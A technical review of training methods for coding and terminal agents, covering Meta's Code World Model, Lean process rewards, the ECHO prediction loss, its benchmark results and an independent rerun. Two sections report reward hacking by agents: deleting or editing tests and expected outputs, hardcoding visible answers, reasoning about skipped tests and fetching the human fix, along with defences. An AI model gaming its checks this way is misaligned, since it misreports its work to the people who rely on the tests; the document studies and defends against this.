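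2. Mid-training on another 5 trillion tokens. Traces, Docker trajectories and related data made up 30% of this, general code 40%, and repeated pre-training data the rest.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of instructions, reasoning and agent trajectories.
4. Reinforcement learning on software repair, contest problems and mathematics, with a variant of GRPO.

The reinforcement-learning loss in stage 4 masks all environment output, so CWM learned to predict observations mainly before it began to learn from its own attempts. ECHO, by contrast, adds a loss for predicting observations during reinforcement learning.

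*CWM* gave failed software repairs partial credit for resembling the human programmer's fix, rather than for the number of tests they passed. A patch earned 1 if it passed all hidden tests, 0 if it failed but was similar enough to the human fix, and −1 otherwise. *CWM* reports that this helped in early trials. The partial credit encourages the model to edit the right place, but it requires a reference fix for every task.

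### What the traces contributed

To separate the effects of the data, the Meta team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models, varying only the last trillion training tokens. CruxEval-O measures how often a model correctly predicts the output of a short Python function. The SWE-bench Verified scores are for models that were fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning.

| Data in mid-training | CruxEval-O | SWE-bench Verified |
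|---|---|---|
| None of the three special datasets | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and Python traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and Docker trajectories | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points but changed software repair by only 0.2 points, which is one problem out of 500. A model can evidently get much better at predicting what code does without getting better at fixing it. But the ablation stops before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit at that stage.

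Docker trajectories added 3.7 points, or about 18 problems. Some of this gain may come from learning from the environment's replies, but the model also learned to imitate the millions of actions by capable agents in the same trajectories. The ablation can't separate the two effects because it doesn't compare the same trajectories with and without a loss on the environment's replies.

The full model solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. It reached 65.8% by writing 16 candidate patches and choosing among them with existing tests and tests it wrote itself. On CruxEval-O it scored 87.7% by writing out a full trace, which averaged 497 tokens, and 94.3% by reasoning in ordinary language, which averaged 1,164. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, matched CWM at about 94% on judging whether small programs ever stop, so a model can also do well with ordinary reasoning.

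In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) examined where the predictions fail. Strings made up 73% of the wrong predictions on CruxEval-O, but only 46% of the correct outputs. This is probably because a model receives text as tokens instead of characters, and the same characters can form different tokens depending on the surrounding text. When Rahmani nested five simple functions, CWM was right every time on small samples of numbers, lists and other non-text data, but only 25% of the time on strings. This matters for terminal agents because a terminal returns only text.

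Rahmani also had CWM follow long sequences of variable swaps. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote the wrong next command and then followed that command correctly. When the true command was inserted at each step, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. An agent's task resembles this easier version, because the agent knows which command it just issued and only has to predict the reply.

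Researchers later tried to make trace prediction useful for writing programs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains models to predict the program's state after debugger commands, such as running to a breakpoint. Maimon and colleagues trained CWM to solve contest problems and to predict the output of its own solutions. The model then used each prediction in place of a real test result to decide whether to submit the program or repair it.

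On one set of contest problems, this model solved 63.2% with its own predictions as feedback and 65.3% with real execution. A version of CWM trained only to solve such problems reached 60.8%, but it wrote a single solution, while the other two setups allowed up to nine repairs. The extra attempts don't fully explain the difference, since the same procedure lowered the score of Qwen3-32B, which had not had this training, by 10.6 points because it predicted outputs badly and ignored the feedback. Prediction seems to help when the model has learned to act on it, and the trace ablation did not include that learning.

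### Proof assistants check every step

A Python trace shows what each line did but not whether the line was right. Proof assistants come closer to showing whether each step is right. In the programming language Lean, for example, a mathematical proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and the software checks that each one is a valid step from the current state of the proof. An accepted proof holds for every case of the theorem, so there are no sample inputs for a model to memorize.

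*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turned these checks into a denser reward. Every tactic in a complete proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05. The tactic with the error scores −0.1, as do all later ones, since they build on an invalid step. The method subtracts the group's success rate from these scores and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token normally names the tactic and so determines the strategy.

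Suppose all attempts at a theorem fail, and one of them has five tactics with the first error in the third. GRPO would provide no training signal from the group. This method gives the first two tactics a weight of −0.05 and the other three −0.1, so the update discourages all five, but the two valid ones only half as strongly.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised pass@64 on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, from 56.7% to 59.2%. GRPO with only the final result gained 1.2 points instead of 2.5. On ProofNet, a second set of problems, pass@64 stayed at about 19%. Using only the scores for single tactics gave 56.8% on MiniF2F, almost no gain, and leaving out the rule about the first error gave 58.2%. On a second model that Kim and Yun tried, the gain over GRPO was only 0.4 points. These are small improvements for feedback that is never wrong about whether a step is valid,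 but Lean doesn't check whether a valid step is useful for the proof.

### Weak tests

Software rarely comes with a proof of correctness, so its reward depends on tests, which check only some of the possible inputs. In experiments by Maimon and colleagues, 86.1% of the final programs written with real execution feedback passed the public tests of a contest problem, but only 65.3% passed the full set. About a quarter of the programs that passed the public tests were therefore wrong or too slow, yet they would have been rewarded as successes if training had used only those tests. On a second set of problems, the figures were 88.5% and 63.8%.

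These are mostly honest mistakes. The problem becomes worse when the model tries to pass the tests instead of solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents agents doing this in software repair by changing tests or expected outputs, writing code that fits only the visible examples, or searching GitHub for the human fix. One agent reasoned about when the test program would skip some of its tests.

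Estimates of how common such behaviour is depend on how it is defined. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an edit to a test file as gaming even if the program is correct, but allows the agent to read the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) secretly holds back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may have the visible tests' answers written into it, though an ordinary bug can produce the same pattern.

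*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using contradictory tests, which require two different outputs for the same input. No program can pass them legitimately, so every pass is a case of gaming. A language model then examined the 166 commands that wrote to the program or test file in 42 such rollouts to find the edits responsible.

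### When the agent can change its own checker

A passing test is useful as a reward only because it usually means that the program works. An agent that can edit the test file can also earn the reward by changing the tests, which is often easier than solving a hard task.

GRPO then amplifies the wrong behaviour. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a difficult repair try to fix the code and fail, and the last one passes by deleting the failing test. Because success is rare in this group, the deletion gets a large advantage, about 3.9, while each failed attempt gets about −0.26. Deleting a test also works on almost any task, unlike a real repair, which is specific to one. If the behaviour spreads until all 16 attempts delete the test, the group produces no gradient to correct it.

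A model that sees a test's expected outputs in its feedback can copy them into its next program. Hidden tests remove much of the incentive to do this, which is partly why Gehring and colleagues kept their private tests separate. CWM's software tasks also used hidden tests, except for 5,700 tasks that the model had never solved. For those, the Meta team put the hidden test into the prompt as a hint. The success rate rose from 0 to about 30%, which gave the model something to learn from, and the team removed the hints later in training.

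Making the tests read-only, or restoring the originals before grading, blocks direct edits. The protection must also cover settings, stored expected outputs and skip markers, which can decide whether a test passes. *FrogNano* (2026) looks for edits that survive grading because they can hide that a patch has broken something that used to work. Even with read-only tests, an agent can write the visible answers into its program. It can also download the human fix, even if the tests are hidden, unless its network access is restricted.

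Tampering with tests affects a prediction loss differently from an outcome reward. If an agent deletes a test and the terminal then prints that all tests passed, the outcome reward is wrong, but the printed line is still an accurate record of what that command produced in that container. Training the agent to predict the line rewards it for expecting that output, with no extra reward for the word "passed".

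## Does learning to predict terminal output make a better agent?

ECHO combines prediction and reinforcement learning in a single update, unlike the training of Meta's Code World Model. Shrivastava and colleagues, who published the method in May 2026, trained agents with GRPO and also trained them to predict what the terminal printed after each of their commands. This helped models that had never been trained on expert demonstrations. For models that had, the benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was close to zero, and in one later experiment by another group ECHO did clearly worse than GRPO.

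### The loss

ECHO adds one term to the GRPO loss:

$$L_{\text{ECHO}} = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{env}}, \qquad L_{\text{env}} = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t \in O'} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The GRPO term still covers the action tokens. In the new term, $O$ is the set of all observation tokens in a rollout, and $O'$ is the subset that the agent has to predict. The sum is the same cross-entropy that SFT uses, applied to the terminal's text instead of a demonstrator's. The new term's weight, $\lambda$, is usually 0.05.

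Dividing by $|O|$ keeps long outputs from dominating training, so a rollout that prints an enormous log has about as much influence as one that prints a few lines. Terminal output can be much longer than the agent's own text. In one recorded episode in Microsoft's *The durable asset is the loop you own. OpenEnv is its protocol*, 4,659 of the 5,247 trainable tokens (89%) came from the environment.

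The extra term requires no additional rollout or forward pass, because GRPO already computes everything it needs:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the harness saves the commands and replies as one sequence of tokens.
2. The trainer runs the model over the whole sequence once, which is called a forward pass. It can't skip the replies, because the probability of each command depends on the replies before it.
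3. This pass gives a probability distribution for the next token at every position, including the positions inside the replies.
4. GRPO looks up the probabilities of the action tokens. ECHO also looks up those of the terminal-output tokens and sums their negative logarithms.
5. The trainer adds the two losses and computes the weight update from the total in a single backward pass.

Wolfe points out that the new term is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a fixed advantage. Clipping aside, GRPO changes a token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, so giving every observation token the same small positive advantage amounts to ordinary next-token training on those tokens. Microsoft uses this form in OpenEnv, a shared protocol for training environments, because a trainer then has to change only one list of numbers. *True Agents Model the World* (2026), from the AI company Prime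 Intellect, takes up the same idea.

In the CSV example, two of the 16 attempts succeeded, and GRPO gave the actions in each failed attempt a weight of −0.38. ECHO keeps that weight and gives the terminal output, here the traceback and the column names, a weight of +0.05. Each weight is averaged over the tokens of its kind, either actions or terminal output. If all 16 attempts had failed, the actions would have a weight of 0 but the terminal output would still have a weight of +0.05, so the update would only train the model to predict what the terminal printed.

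The new term doesn't mark any command as good or bad. It can affect the agent's choices only because the same weights produce both the predictions and the commands. The hope is that a model that can better predict what a command will print will also be better at choosing which command to run. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Shrivastava and colleagues say only that this "plausibly" happens, and whether it causes the gains is a separate question.

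The general idea is older than language-model agents. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind presented UNREAL, an agent that played Atari games and explored 3D mazes. Rewards there can be rare, so the agent also trained on auxiliary tasks, such as predicting whether a reward was about to arrive and learning how to change the pixels on its screen. These tasks shared most of a network with the agent's policy, so training on them could improve the agent's internal representation of the game even when it scored nothing. UNREAL needed separate output layers for its auxiliary tasks, but ECHO can use a language model as it is, because the model already predicts text and terminal output is also text.

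### Which tokens to predict

The harness's reply contains the command's output, preceded by a fixed warning about the format if the agent's last tool call was malformed. ECHO trains only on the output.

Shrivastava and colleagues left out the warnings because the model memorizes them. The cross-entropy on warning tokens started at about 5.6 nats and fell below 0.05 within 60 training steps, after which the model had almost nothing left to learn from them. The cross-entropy on terminal output levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10 nats. They attribute this remaining loss to details that vary from task to task, such as file names and byte counts, and consider it an advantage that these tokens keep producing a gradient. But to the extent that such details are unpredictable, the gradient from them is noise.

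### How much weight to give them

The weight $\lambda$ matters a good deal. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values:

| $\lambda$ | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.005 | too weak to have a reliable effect; prediction sometimes got worse during training |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | useful |
| 0.1 | the agent stopped improving or got worse |
| 0.2 | some runs collapsed into rollouts with easily predicted, useless output |

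The collapse at 0.2 is odd because the loss only trains the agent to predict the output of commands it has already chosen, and doesn't reward it for choosing commands with predictable output. A likely explanation is that large prediction updates disturb the weights that the agent also needs for writing commands. Its commands get worse and tend to produce the same few outputs, which then make up much of the next round of training.

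Within the useful range, the weight can stay fixed throughout training. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty barely affect the update, so the new term's influence shrinks as the model's predictions improve.

The paper's main text gives a value of 0.05 for all reported experiments, but its appendix gives 0.05 for the models without demonstrations and 0.02 for the model that had them. This discrepancy matters when comparing ECHO with the later rerun.

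### The experiments

The training set contained 8,770 terminal tasks. Most were new, generated with a modified version of the *Endless Terminals* pipeline, and the rest came from two existing collections. To confirm that each task was solvable, GPT-5 had to succeed at least once in 16 attempts. Each run lasted 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the GRPO and ECHO runs used the same training recipe except for the added loss.

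Shrivastava and colleagues started from three models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and the version of Qwen3-8B that had already been through SFT on GLM-4.6's demonstrations. They tested on four sets of tasks:

- val100, 100 tasks held out from the training collection;
- ITD, 71 tasks, mostly on data processing, system operations and development tools, taken from an older Terminal-Bench and a related development set;
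- TBLite, 100 tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench but easier, so that small models can solve some of them;
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, with its 89 tasks and a different harness from the one used in training.

All figures are percentages. The first three sets show pass@1 over eight attempts per task, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (TB2) had five attempts per task.

| Starting model | Training | val100 | ITD | TBLite | TB2 pass@1 | TB2 pass@5 |
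|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 34.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.57 | 4.49 |
| | GRPO | 54.9 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 2.70 | 8.99 |
| | ECHO | 63.7 | 18.9 | 11.4 | 5.17 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | none | 38.5 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.62 | 12.36 |
| | GRPO | 63.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 7.64 | 17.98 |
| | ECHO | 73.1 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 7.87 | 17.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 35.3 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 4.27 | 12.36 |
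| | GRPO | 60.3 | 17.9 | 9.8 | 5.17 | 13.48 |
| | ECHO | 65.0 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 10.79 | 19.10 |

ECHO beat GRPO in all nine comparisons on the first three sets. The clearest gains were on val100, at 8.8, 9.6 and 4.7 points. According to the appendix, the uncertainty of a 100-task average is about 2.5 points, so several of the smaller gains on ITD and TBLite could individually be due to chance. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gain in all nine comparisons.

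The best-known result is that ECHO roughly doubled pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but it rests on few successes. In 445 attempts, Qwen3-8B succeeded 12 times after GRPO and 23 times after ECHO. The counts were 23 and 48 for Qwen3-14B, and 34 and 35 for the model with demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.5 points for each score, which implies about 2.1 points for the difference between two scores. The 14B gain of 5.6 points is over two and a half times that error, but the 8B gain of 2.5 points is only slightly larger than it and could easily be luck. These errors cover only the testing of a finished model, and a second training run with a different random seed might produce a different score.

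The comparison at 14B is also weak because GRPO did badly there. It raised the model's pass@1 only from 4.27% to 5.17%, leaving it below the smaller model with demonstrations. ECHO scored about double that, which is easier than doubling a good result. Still, ECHO's 10.79% is the highest score in the table, so the model did learn something that the other runs missed. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for both tasks, while in a smaller one they compete for capacity.

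Microsoft adds that including the new term hardly changes the reward during training and that the difference appears on held-out tasks. This is somewhat surprising, since the val100 tasks come from the same collection as the training tasks. If this pattern holds for these runs, plain GRPO may have learned things about the training tasks that didn't carry over even to very similar ones.

### Speed and wasted turns

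ECHO also needed fewer training steps at 8B. On the combined score from val100, ITD and TBLite, GRPO reached its best result at step 460, and ECHO got there at step 240. With demonstrations, GRPO took 400 steps and ECHO took 260. At 14B, both runs peaked at step 380, so ECHO was no faster, but its final score was higher. Microsoft quotes a figure of 2.3 times faster, which is the best of six comparisons and comes from TBLite alone. In the worst of the six, ECHO took 300 steps and GRPO took 220.

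The trained agents often worked more efficiently as well. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where each attempt had a 20-minute limit, ECHO cut the share of attempts that ran out of time from 19.8% to 9.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 45.2% to 24.7% for the model with demonstrations. Fewer timeouts don't seem to explain the higher scores. The model with demonstrations timed out far less often but solved only one more attempt, while Qwen3-14B timed out slightly more often (43.1% against 40.7%) and had the largest gain.

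### Did the agents learn to predict the terminal?

An agent could score well at predicting its own terminal output by sticking to dull commands. To rule this out, Shrivastava and colleagues measured prediction on 2,168 rollouts by a different and stronger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the cross-entropy per token of terminal output, in nats:

| Model | val100 | ITD | TBLite |
|---|---|---|---|
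| Qwen3-8B, before and after ECHO | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.46 → 0.32 | 0.35 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B, before and after ECHO | 0.24 → 0.07 | 0.39 → 0.31 | 0.30 → 0.23 |

For the 8B model, this means the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 75% to 93% on val100 and from 63% to 73% on ITD. So the agents learned to predict the terminal, including in situations that another agent had created, but most of the improvement was on tasks like those in training.

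GRPO alone barely changed these numbers, even though it raised the 8B model's success on val100 from 34% to 55%. An agent can evidently become much better at terminal tasks without becoming much better at predicting terminal output, though this doesn't show that prediction is useless.

### How much of the demonstrations it replaces

Shrivastava and colleagues also asked how much of the benefit of demonstrations ECHO could provide without any. They took the 8B model's score after GRPO as the starting point and measured two gains from there: the gain from demonstrations followed by GRPO, and the gain from ECHO with no demonstrations. The second gain divided by the first is the share recovered:

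| Test | Gain from demonstrations | Gain from ECHO | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| val100 | 8.58 | 8.72 | 101.6% |
| ITD | 2.57 | 2.67 | 103.9% |
| TBLite | 2.16 | 1.92 | 88.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@1 | 4.94 | 2.47 | 50.0% |

Only the first percentage deserves much trust. On ITD and TBLite, the gain from demonstrations is about as large as the measurement error, and dividing one number that uncertain by another can give almost any result. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 50% represents 11 extra successes out of 22.

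Shrivastava and colleagues interpret the difference between val100 and Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a difference between two kinds of knowledge. An agent can learn what a terminal does by watching its output. Output is less helpful for learning how to break up a long task, when to stop inspecting files and start editing, or when the work is finished. Demonstrations show these things directly. The scores fit this interpretation. The model with demonstrations solved 5.62% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before any reinforcement learning, slightly more than Qwen3-8B solved after 500 steps of ECHO.

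Combining the two sources of knowledge helped on val100. Training on demonstrations and then with ECHO gave 73.1%, about ten points more than either ECHO alone or demonstrations with GRPO.

### Training with no reward at all

According to Shrivastava and colleagues, ECHO grew out of asking how a continual-learning agent could improve just by acting, with no verifier to judge it. To test this, they took their strongest 8B ECHO model, removed the GRPO term and trained it for up to 100 more steps on prediction alone. The model still attempted tasks, but the update used no reward, test result or loss on the model's own actions.

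For this they added a fourth set, PyTerm, of 928 generated tasks focused on writing Python scripts. They trained the model on 828 of them and tested it on the other 100. Before the extra training, it solved about 11.3% of PyTerm tasks.

| Practice tasks | Rollouts used | Change on the same kind of task | Change on val100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| val100 | all | +3.8 points | +3.8 points |
| PyTerm | only those with valid tool calls | +10.0 points | −0.9 points |
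| ITD | only those with valid tool calls | +5.2 points | +0.4 points |
| TBLite | only those with valid tool calls | −3.9 points | −0.4 points |

The PyTerm result is remarkable: the model nearly doubled its success rate on new tasks without ever finding out whether it had solved one.

The filter mattered on the harder tasks, where the agent often wrote malformed tool calls, hit parsing errors and got stuck in loops. Training on those rollouts mainly taught it what its own mistakes look like, so Shrivastava and colleagues kept only rollouts in which every tool call was valid. A parser can check this, so the filter needs no verifier, though it adds a little outside judgement about what a good rollout looks like.

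On TBLite, the same recipe reduced the model's successes by about a third, even though the model had started at a similar level on PyTerm. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that the feedback is the cause. When a Python script fails, the traceback usually identifies the line to change, as `KeyError: 'date'` does in the CSV task. TBLite tasks more often depend on configuration, running processes and files that the output doesn't show, so a model can learn to predict the output without learning what to do next. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the result. It also doesn't fit ITD especially well, because ITD includes system operations too and results there improved.

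The model in this experiment had already been through 500 steps of training with rewards, so it knew how to attempt the tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn terminal work from prediction alone. The val100 figure also comes from step 70, the run's best step. Someone without a verifier wouldn't have known to stop there, or that the run on TBLite was making the agent worse.

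### An independent rerun

Zhang and colleagues at AWS AI Labs ran ECHO on their own models and tasks, as a comparison for their main interest, a related method called ActObs that trains on observations during SFT. They first trained their agents with SFT on the 50,000 recorded trajectories by DeepSeek-V3.2, with the loss on actions only. They then trained the agents for 135 steps on 2,392 tasks from *Endless Terminals*, using either GRPO or ECHO at $\lambda = 0.05$.

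Each finished model had 16 attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, over three times as many as in the Microsoft tests. It also took aider-polyglot, a set of 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Training after SFT | TB2 pass@1 | TB2 pass@4 | TB2 pass@16 | aider-polyglot pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 4.5 | 10.4 | 16.9 | 1.4 |
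| | GRPO | 5.6 | 11.1 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| | ECHO | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 9.2 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 3.9 |
| | GRPO | 12.3 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| | ECHO | 9.6 | 16.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 |

At 4B, ECHO and GRPO were practically equal. At 8B, ECHO's pass@1 was 2.7 points lower than GRPO's, a difference nearly four times its standard error. ECHO improved on SFT by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.1 for GRPO.

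ECHO compares better with GRPO on the other 8B results. It succeeded in fewer attempts (137 against 175 out of 1,424) but solved more different tasks (23 against 21), so it scored higher at pass@16. Its choices of next token were also less certain on average. Such an agent varies more between attempts, which makes it less reliable in a single attempt but more likely to find a solution eventually. ECHO also scored 2.1 points higher on aider-polyglot, but given the errors on those scores, the difference could be due to chance.

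At first sight, the rerun contradicts the Microsoft results, but the two studies started from different places. Zhang and colleagues gave all their agents demonstrations first, and in the Microsoft experiments, too, ECHO gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after demonstrations. Putting all the comparisons side by side, including the two in which Zhang and colleagues started from ActObs, gives a fairly consistent picture:

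| Study | Starting point | GRPO | ECHO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, no demonstrations | 2.7 | 5.2 | +2.5 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, no demonstrations | 5.2 | 10.8 | +5.6 |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, demonstrations | 7.6 | 7.9 | +0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, demonstrations | 5.6 | 5.9 | +0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, demonstrations | 12.3 | 9.6 | −2.7 |
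| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, ActObs | 7.2 | 5.9 | −1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, ActObs | 11.0 | 11.4 | +0.4 |

None of the five runs that began with demonstrations gained as much as half a point from ECHO. A plausible reason is that demonstrations already teach an agent how to work in a terminal, so learning to predict its output adds less. This can't be the full explanation, because the Microsoft model with demonstrations gained 9.6 points on val100.

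The loss of 2.7 points needs another explanation, which may be the weight. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, while the Microsoft appendix gives 0.02 for the model that started from demonstrations. If 0.05 is too strong for such models, the rerun tested ECHO at a bad setting. Zhang and colleagues also trained for only 135 steps instead of 500, and they had less reason to tune ECHO because it wasn't their own method. A rerun with several weights and random seeds would settle much of this.

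### Small models and low scores

ECHO's best pass@1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 11.4% in the AWS rerun, is low by current standards. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 73.2% in June 2026, with the same harness Shrivastava and colleagues used for this test. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on this version because it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

The benchmark has also changed. Version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, partly because some had instructions that didn't match their tests, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% on that version by October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Version 4.0 then removed the tasks that had become too easy, according to Terminal-Bench. Copilot Fusion leads on version 4.1 with 71.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page.

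Frontier systems are much larger, so small open models make a fairer comparison. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with nothing but outcome rewards and a large supply of generated tasks. *Terminal-World* (2026) and *ReTerm* (2026) also train models of about this size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, their scores compare with ECHO's as follows:

| Model | Score | Reported by |
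|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with ECHO | 5.2% | Shrivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B with ECHO | 10.8% | Shrivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B with outcome rewards, best run | 12% | *SETA* |
| Terminal-World-8B | 15.7% | *Terminal-World* |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no further training | 20.2% | *ReTerm* |
| Tmax-9B | 33% | Ivison and colleagues |
| ReTerm-9B | 34.8% | *ReTerm* |

The *SETA* result is the strongest challenge to ECHO because it also started from Qwen3-8B and used reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Better training tasks seem to have improved this model more than predicting terminal output did. Switching to a newer base model helps even more, since Qwen3.5-9B solves 20.2% of tasks before any training for terminal work.

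Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. The untrained Qwen3-8B gets 1.6% in the Microsoft tests, 2.7% in those by Zhang and colleagues and 3.1% on average in *SETA*. This 1.5-point spread comes from time limits, context lengths and other details of the setup, and it is more than half of ECHO's 2.5-point lead over GRPO at 8B. Tmax-9B's score likewise drops from 33% to 27.2% in *ReTerm*. Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem, so ECHO's lead over GRPO is more informative than its place in the table.

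A signal like this also ought to help weak models most, since their rewards carry so little information. Every ECHO run described here began with a model that solved less than 10% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the gains at 8B and 14B are poor evidence of how ECHO would affect an agent that already solves half of its training tasks.

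## Why are the environment's replies usually left out of training?

Agent training inherited its loss mask from chat training, where the mask removes the user's messages from the loss so that the model learns only from the assistant's answers. When researchers began to fine-tune agents, they stored trajectories in the same format, with the environment's replies in place of the user's messages, so the mask covered those too. Reinforcement learning later added a sound argument for masking the replies, but that argument concerns the policy gradient, the reward-weighted update that GRPO and PPO use. It doesn't rule out training a model to predict the replies.

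### From chat to agents

Pre-training counts every token in the loss, but fine-tuning for chat normally doesn't. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the trainer sets the loss on the instruction to zero, so the model learns only from the response. *Maistros* (2026), which describes a Greek language model, credits this version of the loss to Touvron and colleagues and gives the usual reason for it, that the model should not learn to write like its users.

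Some evidence supports the practice. *Compass* (2024), which describes a Southeast Asian model, compared training on answers alone with training on both questions and answers, and found that answers alone gave a better chat model. Training on answers alone also gave a lower training loss, but that means little, because the two losses average over different tokens and users' questions are hard to predict.

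The earliest agents learned from the whole trajectory. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the now common format in which reasoning, actions and observations alternate. They fine-tuned two smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories, training them to predict the observations as well as the reasoning and actions.

A year later, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested the choice directly in *FireAct*. They fine-tuned models on GPT-4's trajectories for answering questions with Google search, once with the search results masked and once without. Averaged over four mixes of training data, masking raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.8 points and lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's by about 2. Single scores had a standard error of about 2 points, and they concluded that "learning world modelling" had no consistent effect. The headline scores of their two Llama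 2 models, 26.2% and 34.4%, match the unmasked runs, so *FireAct* seems to have trained on the search results, although later work cites it as an example of masking.

The same month, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the other approach in *AgentTuning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,866 trajectories from six kinds of task, including ALFWorld and WebShop, mixed with ordinary conversations so that the model would keep its general abilities. To combine the two, they converted everything to the format of Vicuna, an earlier chat model. The environment's replies became user messages, and the loss covered only the model's messages. In this format, the traceback from the CSV task would count as a user message and be left out of the loss.

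### What a policy gradient does to a traceback

In reinforcement learning, the case for the mask follows from the mathematics. The probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$P(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; \prod_t P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is an action, $o_t$ is the observation that follows it, and $h_t$ is everything before the action. The model's weights $\theta$ appear only in the first product. Changing the weights affects which commands the agent runs, but not what the terminal prints in response to a given command. The gradient of the expected reward therefore has terms for the action tokens but none for the observations.

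If a trainer includes the observations anyway, each of their tokens is weighted by the advantage of its rollout. In the CSV task, this weight was positive for the two successful attempts and negative for the 14 failed ones. If only failed attempts met a certain error message, the update would make that message less probable in the situation where the terminal prints it. If instead all 16 attempts began with the same command and got the same traceback, the weights would add up to zero and the updates would roughly cancel. Either way, the model does not learn what the terminal prints, and at best learns which outputs tend to accompany success.

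A prediction loss has no such problem, because its weight on the observations is positive whether the rollout succeeded or failed.

Papers on tool-using agents often give the first argument without considering the second kind of loss. *R-Search* (2025) masks retrieved documents because they would add noise to the gradient. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, warns of "corrupting the policy gradient with tokens the model never chose". Both concerns are valid for the loss these papers use.

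### Search-R1's ablation

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, tested the mask on agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Each search adds three passages to the rollout, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference exactly. They trained two models with PPO, with and without a mask on the retrieved passages. The scores are averages over seven sets of questions:

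| Model | Passages masked | Passages not masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.3% | 26.2% |

The masked version was better on all seven sets at 7B and on five of seven at 3B.

When Jin and colleagues removed the mask in this experiment, they applied the PPO objective to the retrieved text as well, so they were comparing masking with a full-strength policy gradient on Wikipedia passages. The result is good evidence against using the policy gradient on retrieved text. They did not test a separate prediction loss of any size, so the experiment doesn't show whether training the model to predict that text would help or hurt.

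The size of the gap also calls for caution, because instability alone can evidently produce differences of eight points in this setup. The same 7B model trained using GRPO with the mask averaged 35.0%, hardly better than PPO without the mask, and GRPO's reward had collapsed late in training.

*Tool-Star* (2025) reports a more dramatic failure without the mask. The reward of its 3-billion-parameter agent, which used several tools, including a search engine and a Python interpreter, quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier single-tool experiments and suggests that replies from several tools make reinforcement learning less stable. This ablation also removed the mask from reinforcement learning without trying a prediction loss.

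### Objections that do apply to prediction

A model that learns to predict tool output might start calling a tool and then inventing the result. The harness normally prevents this. In Search-R1, for example, generation stops at the tag that closes a search query, and the harness inserts the retrieved passages before the model continues. The risk is greater in a harness that lets the model keep writing after a tool call.

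*ReToolSQL* raises a different objection, that the model would memorize the rows a database returns. This concern is reasonable when an agent trains on a few databases and must later work on others. It is weaker when every task has its own container and files, since memorizing one task's files doesn't help with the next.

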